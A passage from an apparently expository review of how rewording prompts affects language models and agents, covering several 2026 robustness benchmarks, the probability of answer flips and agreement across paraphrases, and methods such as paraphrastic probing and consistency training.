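| Tool names and data formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Every agent was less robust to reworded instructions than to tool faults, a result Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that a timeout produces an error message the agent can respond to, while a misread instruction usually produces none. Accuracy was a poor predictor of prompt robustness. The most accurate agent solved 80.0% of its tasks and scored 0.90 for prompt robustness, while an agent that solved 50.3% had the highest score, 0.96.

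Some of the paraphrases may not be equivalent to the originals. In one published example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In another example, from a stronger rewriting setting that the main results don't use, a customer's three checked bags become three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. The protocol removes leftover formatting and very short outputs, but it lists no check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Such errors could raise or lower the scores.

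*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in mostly smaller models. It tested 21 models, nearly all open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Typos and rewordings, whether in the request or in the tool descriptions, lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in every model. Tool errors lowered it by about 30 points on average. For OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, the drops were 4.9 and 27.6 points.

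Differences between the tests could explain much of the disagreement. In the fault tests of *AgentRobustBench*, the first tool call always failed, and the score depended on what the model did next. The agents in the Rabanser study met faults less often and had many more steps to work around them. The *AgentRobustBench* tasks also came from single-turn tests of tool calling, so a misread request could affect few later steps. Agents may therefore be more sensitive to wording on longer tasks, but neither study varied task length while keeping everything else the same.

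### Flips that cancel out

Prompt robustness compares two averages, so like average accuracy, it can hide flips that cancel out. An agent that solves tasks 1 to 13 of the 26 τ-bench tasks in the original wording and tasks 7 to 19 in a paraphrase gets the maximum score of 1, although its results flipped on 12 tasks. Because the score is capped at 1, an agent that does better on the paraphrases also gets the same score as one whose accuracy doesn't change.

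Some flips would occur even without rewording. Rabanser and colleagues measured run-to-run variation by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of the five original runs that succeeded, and averaging over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The 15 agents' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, so they often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next.

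This variation makes small differences in prompt robustness hard to interpret, especially on τ-bench. If an agent solves 60% of tasks, scores 0.7 for consistency between runs and attempts each paraphrase once, its prompt robustness has a standard error from chance alone of about 0.06 on the 26 τ-bench tasks and 0.025 on the 165 GAIA tasks. A score of 0.87 would be about two standard errors below 1 on τ-bench and about five on GAIA.

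### Changes to words and changes to layout

The hurried paraphrases change vocabulary, spelling and sentence structure at once. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tried to separate changes to the words from changes to the presentation. They used 1,530 questions from three sets (GSM8K, a harder mathematics test, and questions that combine facts from several documents) and about 11,150 variants of those questions. They changed the words by paraphrasing the question or replacing a few words with synonyms, and changed the presentation by reordering sentences, altering the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence.

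Ten models, from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered them in two scaffolds. In one, the model only wrote out its reasoning, and in the other it alternated between reasoning and actions. A variant counted as inconsistent if the model's final answer to it differed from its answer to the original, whether or not either answer was right. Zhang and Guo then matched the two kinds of variant by how much of the text they changed. Across 68 combinations of model, question set and scaffold, the inconsistency rate averaged 19.69 percentage points higher for word changes.

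Part of this gap could come from paraphrases that changed the meaning of the task. Simple rules produced the presentation changes, but Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, wrote the word changes, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked them. Any faulty paraphrases would raise only the rate for word changes. The result also depends on the judge. When a second model re-examined 1,486 decisions, it agreed only moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). By the second model's judgments, the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations.

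The gap also varied greatly between models. Without the Qwen models it was 11.10 points, which implies a gap of about 40 points for the Qwen models alone. Zhang and Guo then tested Qwen2.5-14B, which they had left out of the main experiment. They had predicted a clear gap for capable models on the arithmetic and multi-document questions, but it was 1.08 points on those questions and 0.38 on the harder mathematics. The study compares each variant with a single run of the original, so run-to-run variation adds to both rates. This shouldn't create a gap between them, but it means neither rate alone measures the effect of rewording.

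The written steps of Qwen2.5-14B give some evidence about where two runs diverge. In 1,800 runs, word changes altered the first step about as much as presentation changes did. From the second step on, the model's reasoning after a word change was 5.6 to 10.5 points less similar to the original reasoning than after a presentation change. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence", because a monitor that looked only at the first action would miss it. However, a model that reads "purchased" will probably write "purchased" where it would otherwise have written "bought", so the text can change while the reasoning stays the same. The extra drift also had little effect on this model's final answers, which changed only about one point more often after word changes than after presentation changes.

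### Household tasks with unfamiliar names

Stronger evidence that wording can stop an agent from acting comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house in which an agent opens drawers, picks up objects and moves them. Its instructions follow fixed templates, such as "put a book in sidetable". In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) changed only the phrasing, rewriting 226 instructions in 29 ways each for a total of 6,554 paraphrases. Some change the form of the request, as in "could you put a book in the sidetable?", and others rename the objects, as in "put a novel in the end table".

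They tested five models with no special training for ALFWorld, along with versions of Qwen2.5 trained on ALFWorld's templates with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA in the table are different methods of reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Success, original (%) | Success, paraphrased (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 24B, not trained on ALFWorld | 80.7 | 63.8 | 20.9 |
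| Qwen3 14B, not trained on ALFWorld | 82.1 | 60.1 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GiGPO | 95.8 | 61.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | 86.0 | 49.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 75.8 | 50.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, StraTA | 91.6 | 53.2 | 41.9 |

The relative fall ranged from 21% to 52% across the agents tested. Paraphrasing also changed the rankings. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO led Qwen3 14B by 13.7 points on the original instructions but by only 1.7 on the paraphrases. The PPO version was 10.2 points better than the GRPO version on the originals and slightly worse on the paraphrases.

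Most of the loss came from renamed objects. The trained agents still did well with polite requests and added adjectives, but the trained 7-billion-parameter models typically succeeded less than 20% of the time when a synonym replaced an object's name. They still knew what the synonyms meant. Given the complete list of object names in ALFWorld, they matched a synonym to the right one nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. But they often failed to use this knowledge when acting. When the trained agents could see the target object and hadn't yet picked it up, they took it at over 90% of steps with the original names but at only 20 to 56% with synonyms.

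This failure is more understandable because the agent can see only part of the house. If an agent is looking for a "novel" and finds a "book", it doesn't know whether an unopened drawer contains something called a novel. Kim and colleagues designed each paraphrase to identify a single object, but the agent can't confirm this without searching the whole house. The paraphrase therefore gives the agent a harder decision than the original, even though both describe the same result.

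To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues added a small program that compares the object name in the instruction with the names of the objects seen so far. If the program estimates that a better match is unlikely to turn up later, it rewrites the instruction with the name the environment uses. This raised the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent's success on the paraphrases from 61.8% to 77.4%. The model was not trained further, so the gain is good evidence that mismatched names caused a large part of the loss.

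### Comparing whole runs

Success rates can't show whether an agent took different actions to reach the same result when a task was reworded. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, therefore compare the whole sequence of actions in each run. One measure uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the proportions of each action in two runs. The other compares the order of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one.

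Suppose one run goes search, open, edit, test, and another goes search, edit, open, test. Both contain the same four actions, so their similarity in composition is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the four actions, so their similarity in order is 0.5.

To separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation, Raj and colleagues use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In terms of average similarities between runs, its square is

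D = (original with original) + (paraphrase with paraphrase) − 2 × (original with paraphrase)

If all three averages are 0.7, D is 0, and the paraphrase made no difference beyond run-to-run variation. If the average similarity between original and paraphrased runs drops to 0.6 while the other two averages stay at 0.7, D rises to 0.2. D is more informative than the test of pass-or-fail results. That test checks only whether an agent is perfectly consistent, which a single disagreement rules out.

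They tested two agents built on models from 2025, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Kimi K2 in the open scaffold OpenHands. The tasks involved fixing software, transforming data and calling functions. Pass-or-fail results stayed fairly consistent, at 0.75 to 0.90, when the instruction was changed, including by paraphrasing it or inserting irrelevant text. Some changes to the environment were much more damaging. When the function-calling tasks switched from JSON to XML, Kimi K2's accuracy fell to 0.1% because it kept writing malformed XML. The Rabanser study found agents robust to changes of format, but its changes were milder.

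In another test, the agents had to fetch the description of a software bug from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini used nearly the same mix of tools as before (similarities of 0.93 and 0.97) but in a different order (0.55 and 0.58). Some of that reordering would probably have happened with an unchanged prompt, since repeated runs of the same prompt have order similarities of 0.58 to 0.78 in the Princeton University tracker, although for other models and tasks.

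The timing of the differences suggests where the environment limited their effect. When Raj and colleagues gave more weight to later actions, GPT-5-mini's order similarity in the issue-tracker test rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so its runs differed mostly at the start and became more alike later. We would expect this if each agent gathers information in its own way but then has to repair the same code. For Kimi K2 on the data tasks, the same weighting lowered the similarity from 0.43 to 0.36, so its runs were still diverging near the end, when there was less opportunity to recover.

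These measures record which tool an agent used but miss much of what it asked the tool to do. The office agent's searches for "supplier" and "vendor" would count as the same action, even though they return different files. Raj and colleagues recognize the need for measures that include each call's content.

### A robot that ignores its instructions

An agent can also be unaffected by rewording because it ignores the instruction. In *HumanoidToolBench*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.7, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a humanoid robot. In one fixed simulated scene, the robot had to choose a suitable tool and break two blocks of ice. It made 100 attempts with each of three instructions.

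| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| "Pick the tool and break the ice blocks" | 77% |
| "Break the ice blocks using a tool you pick" | 70% |
| "The weather is nice today" | 84% |

The prompt-robustness formula gives the paraphrase a score of 0.91 and the remark about the weather a perfect 1. The drop from 77% to 70% is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 6 points, so there is no clear evidence that the paraphrase did harm. The remark about the weather was only 7 points above the original, so the results don't show that it helped either. They do show that the robot could complete the task without any relevant instruction.

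This is probably because each training scene allowed only one task, so the robot could learn to break ice whenever it saw ice, whatever the instruction said. Jang and colleagues note that testing whether a robot follows instructions requires an instruction that conflicts with what the scene suggests, such as asking it to leave the ice alone. Similarly, a test of invariance for any agent should include some requests that look similar but call for a different action, to check that the agent changes its behaviour.

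### The effect of the scaffold

The program that Kim and colleagues added made paraphrased tasks easier without changing the model, and a faulty scaffold can make tasks harder. While checking the scaffold for GAIA, the Princeton University team found that its agent had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Those tasks would have looked hard for any model, however they were worded. The scaffold also left the correct answers in a folder that the agent could open, which could make other tasks look easier than they were. The team fixed both problems before publishing its final results, but it used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another could have given different robustness scores.

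A change of scaffold can therefore make a forecast wrong even when the model stays the same. The 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent failed 38% of the paraphrased household tasks without the added program and 23% with it, so a forecast based on the first figure would have overestimated the improved agent's failures. Because difficulty depends on the agent as well as the task, a forecast has to specify both the scaffold and the model.

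## Whether disagreement across wordings marks a hard question

If a model changes its answer when a user rewords a question, the question may be hard for that model. A tester could give the model a few equivalent versions and treat any conflict between the answers as a warning of failure. Simple probability shows when this test works and when it flags the wrong questions.

### Flips between right and wrong

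Suppose a model solves a question with probability p, averaged over a large pool of wordings, and a tester draws two wordings at random. The first succeeds and the second fails with probability p(1 − p). The reverse has the same probability, so the chance that the two results differ is

2p(1 − p)

The chance of a flip is highest, at 0.5, for a question the model solves half the time, and falls towards 0 for easier or harder questions. A low rate of flips therefore means the question is either easy or hard, but doesn't show which.

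The formula holds whether the flips come from chance or from the wording.

Flips between right and wrong answers do track difficulty when a model solves nearly every question more often than not, because they become more common as p, the chance of a correct answer, falls from 1 to 0.5. On an easy test, a strong model would flip most on the harder questions. On a test with many questions far beyond the model, it would flip most on questions of middling difficulty and rarely on the hardest. Counting flips also requires an answer key, and a tester who has one can count failures instead.

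### Agreement on the answer

Answer agreement doesn't require a key. Two wordings produce the same answer if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong in the same way. Suppose the model spreads its errors evenly over m wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has probability (1 − p)/m, and both wordings produce that particular one with probability ((1 − p)/m)². Adding this up over all m wrong answers gives a total agreement of

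p² + (1 − p)²/m

| Chance of solving the question (p) | Flip between two wordings | Agreement, m = 1 | Agreement, m = 3 | Agreement, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong answers always match each other, and agreement is 0.82 for both the easiest and the hardest question in the table. With ten possible wrong answers, agreement is 0.81 for the easiest question and 0.09 for the hardest. High agreement therefore indicates an easy question only when wrong answers tend to differ from each other.

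Errors are rarely spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. If r_k is the share of errors that go to wrong answer k, the formula still works with m replaced by 1/Σ r_k², the effective number of wrong answers. If a question has ten possible wrong answers, and 80% of errors go to one while the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number is about 1.6. Agreement at p = 0.1 is then 0.53, compared with 0.09 when errors are spread evenly. In the baker's problem, 72 is a tempting wrong answer because it is the number of rolls before the sale, and a model that gives that answer for every wording looks as consistent as one that solves the problem.

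The number of possible wrong answers can greatly affect how well disagreement predicts failure. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 on half of a test's questions and 0.1 on the other half. A tester tries two wordings of each question, flags the question if the answers differ, and uses the flag to predict whether a third attempt will fail. If errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the flag has an AUROC of 0.79. Even knowing the exact chance of a correct answer on each question would give only 0.90, because the agent sometimes fails easy questions and succeeds on hard ones. If only one wrong answer is possible, the flag's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

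### Confidence and consistency

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model is more consistent on questions where it is more confident. They ran eight open models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5, InternLM2 and Mistral families, on four tests with 12 prompt templates each. The templates changed the instruction around the question, for example by giving the model a role. A question's sensitivity score is the share of template pairs in which one result is right and the other wrong, which estimates 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering that question correctly. The score is 0.17 whether the model fails on just one of the 12 templates or succeeds on just one.

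They compared these scores with the models' confidence on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. Confidence here is the probability of the model's preferred option, averaged over the templates. The second column of the table follows from the definition of the score.

| Sensitivity score | Right results out of 12 | Mistral 7B | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
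| 0 to 0.15 | 0 or 12 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 1 or 11 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 2, 3, 9 or 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 4 to 8 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity essentially reflects the model's confidence. All three models were most confident on the questions where their results never changed. But the top row combines questions that a model got right with every template and questions that it got wrong with every template, so a model could have a high average there and still often be confidently and consistently wrong. Confidence varies little among the other three rows, especially for Mistral 7B and InternLM2 7B.

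A comparison on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, suggests that flips identify hard tasks better for some models than for others. GPT-4o had an average accuracy of 79.8% and a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B had 70.8% and 0.07. Each model succeeded with all 12 templates on the tasks it usually solved. On harder tasks, Llama tended to fail with every template, while GPT-4o often succeeded with some and failed with others. Flips would therefore have helped to identify GPT-4o's hard tasks but missed many of Llama's.

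Zhuo and colleagues also report that models are more sensitive to rewording on harder open-ended requests, but the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4 scored five models' responses to reworded requests from two collections. Rewording changed the score by about 0.25 to 0.27 on average in the harder collection, Arena Hard, and by less than 0.04 in the easier one, AlpacaEval. Replacing Llama 3 8B's response with Llama 3 70B's changed the Arena Hard score by only slightly more, 0.275. However, the two collections use different scoring methods, and the researchers warn against comparing their values directly. Some of the changes on Arena Hard may also come from inconsistency in GPT-4's scoring.

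### When wrong answers scatter

Arithmetic problems provide fairly direct evidence that wrong answers can vary across wordings. In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in the original wording and in five paraphrases. More than 90% of its correct solutions matched its answer to at least one paraphrase, compared with about 30% of its wrong solutions. Flagging as wrong every solution that matched none of the paraphrases would give an AUROC of about 0.80.

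The solutions were not fully independent, because each paraphrase's solution continued from the opening steps of the original's solution. This probably raised agreement among both right and wrong answers. The answers were also numbers, so many different wrong answers were possible. Faghih and colleagues found similar scatter on MATH-500, where Llama 3 8B's answers changed mostly from one wrong answer to another.

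SPUQ, a 2024 method cited by Shi and colleagues, uses the same idea to estimate a model's uncertainty by changing the prompt. Any such method has trouble with questions that have one tempting wrong answer, because a model may give that answer to every wording. In the Alice problems, models that did badly most often gave a wrong answer, so a tester who relied on agreement could have classed some very hard questions as easy.

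### Predicting failures from the wording alone

Measuring agreement requires several answers to each question. Predicting success from the question's text, before the model answers, would take less computation. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSET, a test of such predictions. It uses 11,469 questions from TriviaQA (trivia) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents). Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, a 2024 model, wrote nine rewordings of each question and answered all the versions. The task is to predict which versions a model will answer correctly.

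The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of several predictors on the Llama part of the data. The last row is calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that about 45% of the TriviaQA answers and 11% of the HotpotQA answers were correct.

| Predictor | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B predicts its own success | 46.6 | 17.0 |
| Specificity of the words in the question (best of four measures) | 50.6 | 56.5 |
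| BERT-PE, a small model trained on past results | 64.8 | 71.0 |
| Always predicting failure | about 55 | about 89 |

Llama predicted success for more than 90% of the prompts, including most of those it failed. BERT-PE did better, but on HotpotQA it was much less accurate than always predicting failure. Its predictions there were still somewhat informative, since the prompts it predicted would succeed did so 21.7% of the time, about twice the overall success rate.

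Whether the model had answered the original wording correctly was more informative. When it had, it usually answered many of the rewordings correctly too, but otherwise it most often answered only one of the ten versions correctly. We would expect this if difficulty varies greatly between questions and usually varies less between wordings of the same question. However, a tester can use this signal only if they know whether the first answer was right.

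Some rewordings also ask for something different. One original asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the correct answer is Khartoum. A rewording asks for the "geographical location" instead, and Llama's answer, which referred to Sudan's confluence, counted as wrong although it roughly fits the new question. Razavi and colleagues found that the model did better on rewordings that closely resembled the original, and suggest that it may have seen the originals in training. Lost details would produce the same pattern, since a rewording that drops a detail usually resembles the original less.

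*VAP3*, an anonymous manuscript, tries to improve the predictions by using the rewordings together. A small language model takes the question paired with each rewording, estimates the chance of a correct answer for each pair, and averages the estimates. The model is also trained on slightly altered inputs to make it less sensitive to trivial changes such as typos. Its predictions were 69.3% accurate on TriviaQA and 73.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 64.8% and 71.0% for BERT-PE.

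The two sets of results are probably not directly comparable. The precision and recall reported for *VAP3* imply that about 67% of the TriviaQA answers and 23% of the HotpotQA answers were correct, much higher shares than in the BERT-PE results. Always predicting the more common outcome (correct on TriviaQA, incorrect on HotpotQA) would then be right about 67% and 77% of the time. The new method would therefore be 2 or 3 points more accurate than that on TriviaQA and 4 points less accurate on HotpotQA.

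The manuscript also reports results for two measures of how much the rewordings differ in text. These measures predicted success with 42% to 55% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Neither measure uses the model's answers, so these results don't rule out answer agreement as a predictor. But they suggest that examining the wordings alone can't replace collecting several answers.

### Difficulty levels in GAIA

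For agents, the most relevant evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who split their results by GAIA's three difficulty levels. Level 1 tasks need a simple lookup, level 2 tasks several steps of reasoning, and level 3 tasks the coordination of several tools. Every model was less accurate on the harder tasks. But robustness, measured by how much accuracy dropped under disturbances such as tool faults, did not vary systematically with difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on the reasoning a task requires.

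They also expected consistency between repeated runs to form a U-shape, lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. Instead, it usually rose or fell steadily from level 1 to level 3, depending on the model. This result may look like evidence against the formula for flips, but it isn't. The consistency score is

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

which is one minus twice the chance of a flip between two runs. A U-shape appears only if an agent's success rate passes through 50% somewhere near the middle level, as these invented agents show.

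| Agent | Success rate at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Consistency at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.64, 0.16, 0 | falls |
| Medium | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.64, 0, 0.64 | U-shape |
| Weak | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0.16, 0.64 | rises |

Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for the models whose consistency rose with difficulty, suggesting that these models failed consistently on hard tasks because their accuracy there was low. A steady rise or fall in consistency is therefore compatible with the formula. Consistency was thus high on easy levels for some agents and on hard levels for others.

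The result on robustness is even weaker evidence about individual tasks, because averages can hide a relation between difficulty and flipped results. Suppose each level has 50 tasks. At level 1, an agent solves 40 tasks in the original wording, and with a paraphrase it fails two of those but solves two others. At level 3, it solves 15 in the original wording, and with a paraphrase it fails eight of those but solves eight others. Prompt robustness is a perfect 1 at both levels, although results flipped on 4 tasks at level 1 and 16 at level 3. The ratio can show that paraphrases proportionally reduce the number of tasks solved more at harder levels, but not that flips are more common there.

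The paper also doesn't discuss prompt robustness separately in its breakdown by level. It reports that robustness to tool faults and to changes in the environment stayed relatively stable for most models, but neither of these changes the wording of the request. There are only 165 tasks in total, so scores for a single level are also noisier than the overall scores.

The levels only roughly indicate how hard a task is for a particular agent. An agent with 50% accuracy at level 2 might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its consistency would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A better analysis would measure how well the agent's answers to each task agree across some of the runs and wordings, then test whether that agreement predicts success in the remaining runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times in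 its original wording and also in five paraphrases, so their records should allow this.

An agent can give perfectly consistent answers on a task it always fails. For example, an agent that can't open a file may end every run with the same message saying so. All of its errors then go to one "answer", so m in the formula is effectively 1. A tester should therefore count such messages as failures, not answers, before measuring agreement.

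### Voting and probing

Researchers more often use agreement to choose an answer than to predict difficulty. A majority vote works when a model's errors are scattered across different answers, which is also when agreement is informative. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each has a probability of 7%, and a large enough vote will almost certainly select the right answer. If all the errors go to one wrong answer, that answer has a probability of 70% and will win instead.

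Voting over paraphrases alone doesn't seem to help much with arithmetic. It didn't improve GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K in tests by Faghih and colleagues, although better paraphrases might help slightly.

Shi and colleagues developed a more elaborate, four-step method called paraphrastic probing, which uses paraphrases to find where a solution goes wrong.

1. The model solves the original problem and writes several paraphrases of it.
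2. It reads each paraphrase followed by its first solution. At each token of the solution, the method checks whether the model would now prefer a different token, and selects the position where that preference is strongest.
3. The model restarts from that position with ten candidate tokens, finishing the solution once for the original wording and once for each paraphrase.
4. For each candidate, the method counts how many paraphrases lead to the same answer as the original wording. The answer with the highest count wins.

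In one of their examples, 7,000 of the 10,000 spectators at a basketball match are men, and the rest include five times as many children as women. The model first treated all 3,000 remaining spectators as women and answered that there were 15,000 children. When it restarted with "remaining" in place of "women", it divided the 3,000 correctly and found 2,500 children.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of mathematics problems and on ARC-Challenge, the school science test. GSM-Hard is a harder version of GSM8K.

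| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 77.4 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 58.9 |
| Vote over 48 solutions to the original | 80.6 | 31.8 | 37.8 | 60.8 |
| Restart at a random token, choose by paraphrase agreement | 82.1 | 40.3 | 42.1 | 75.7 |
| Restart at the probed token, choose by majority vote | 87.2 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 86.2 |
| Restart at the probed token, choose by paraphrase agreement | 88.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 88.3 |

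Most of the benefit comes from using paraphrases to locate errors. The full method scores 6 to 13 points higher when it restarts at the probed token than at a random one, while choosing the final answer by agreement between paraphrases adds only 1.0 to 2.4 points over an ordinary vote. The gain on ARC-Challenge may be inflated, because a different method with no probing raised the same model's score from 58.9% to 80.7%.

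The full method also helped a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its long reasoning turned off. The model's score rose from 30% to 40% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but only from 23.7% to 26% on the 2025 AIME. On GSM8K, probing took about six to eight times as long as writing a single solution.

The main check of the probed tokens used 100 solutions that Shi and colleagues already knew to be wrong. In those solutions, probing found tokens after which the model rarely recovered. This is evidence that probing can locate an error once a tester knows there is one. To serve as a warning sign, probing would also have to distinguish wrong solutions from right ones, and a paraphrase may change the model's preferred token in both.

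### Training models to agree

Training can make a model's answers more consistent, but it may make agreement across wordings less useful for identifying hard questions. In a study of paraphrased multiple-choice questions, Choi trained three small models to restate each question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that the same option was still correct. The table shows the results on new questions. Spread is the average standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, calculated from the published XParaCon scores, so a lower value means more consistency.

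| Model and subject | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Spread before (points) | Spread after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
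| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In four of the six cases, the model became both more accurate and more consistent. Mistral became slightly less consistent on mathematics, although Choi describes the improvement there as similar to that on general knowledge. Llama became more consistent on mathematics but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, which he presents as a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness in small models.

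One explanation for Llama's result is that the model went from failing some questions in one or two wordings to failing them in all three, which would lower both accuracy and spread. The published averages can't confirm this or show whether the model chose the same wrong option each time. Disagreement between answers would be a less reliable warning sign only if the model tended to repeat the same wrong option.

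Hejabi and colleagues' method, Flip-Flop Consistency, carries this risk more directly because it trains a model towards its own majority answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives these answers to five wordings of each of two problems.

| Problem | Right answer | Answers before training | Pairs that agree, before | Answers after successful training | Pairs that agree, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
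| Easy | 22 | 22, 22, 22, 22, 72 | 6 of 10 | 22 each time | 10 of 10 |
| Hard | 48 | 40, 40, 35, 52, 48 | 1 of 10 | 40 each time | 10 of 10 |

Before training, agreement clearly separates the easy problem from the hard one. After training, agreement is perfect on both, and the one wording of the hard problem that used to succeed now fails. Average accuracy hasn't changed, because the easy problem gained a right answer and the hard one lost its only one. If there were more easy problems than hard ones, accuracy would rise even though agreement no longer showed which problems were hard. The real results, in which both agreement and F1 rose, are consistent with this.

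The arithmetic experiment by Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues gives some evidence that training makes failures more uniform. But their versions were variants of a template and had different answers, so the study doesn't show whether the model would repeat one wrong answer across equivalent wordings.

Adding a worked example to the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Zhuo and colleagues found that it made Qwen 1.5 models noticeably less sensitive to the choice of template on ARC-Challenge, with little improvement in accuracy. If accuracy stays the same while answers change less often across templates, some of the added stability must come from questions that the model now fails more consistently.

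A developer could check how well disagreement still signals a hard question after consistency training by measuring the AUROC of answer agreement on the same new questions before and after the training. If the AUROC falls, the developer could keep a copy of the model from before the training and use disagreement in its answers to flag questions for the trained model. This would work only to the extent that the two models still fail on the same questions, which the developer would need to test separately.

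## Failure patterns that show in advance which tasks are hard

Testers can use answer agreement to flag a hard question only after a model has answered it several times, and they will miss questions that the model always gets wrong in the same way. If failures have a common cause that testers can recognize in the task itself, they could flag both kinds of question before the model's first attempt.

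### From a pattern to a forecast

Suppose an office agent has failed three tasks. It billed the wrong one of two customers called Meyer, sent a report to the wrong one of two finance teams, and updated an old copy of a price list. To predict from these failures whether the agent will fail a new task, a tester needs a hypothesis about what they have in common, for example that each involved two things with nearly the same name. The tester can then check the company's records for that property before the agent starts. If the new task is to book a room at the Berlin office and the company has two Berlin offices, the agent will probably fail.

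Testing the forecast requires rating new tasks for the property, predicting which ones will fail, and comparing the predictions with the results. Tasks that helped to find the pattern don't count, because any short list of results will fit some property by chance. If four of eight tasks fail, and each task has a 50% chance of having a given property, the property matches the failures exactly with a probability of 1 in 256. A tester who tries 200 such properties has a 54% chance of finding a perfect match. That property would have an AUROC of 1 on the original eight tasks but 0.5, on average, on new ones.

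A reason why the property should cause failure makes such accidents less likely, because it limits how many properties the tester tries.

### A prediction from the way models learn

Most of a language model's training is autoregression, or predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes this training should cause in tasks that have nothing to do with probability. They predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, when the task is rare on the Internet and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable. By the same reasoning, they expected models to be sensitive to wording.

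Their argument about improbable answers uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. In a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, only one output fits. With a shift of 13, for example, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The second factor should make no difference in this case, but a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so other outputs remain possible and the second factor can still matter.

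Suppose a model estimates the fit at 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.1 for a similar wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common, the correct one scores higher. But if the wrong one is 20 times as common, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for the correct sentence and 2 for the wrong one, so the wrong one scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's mistakes should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

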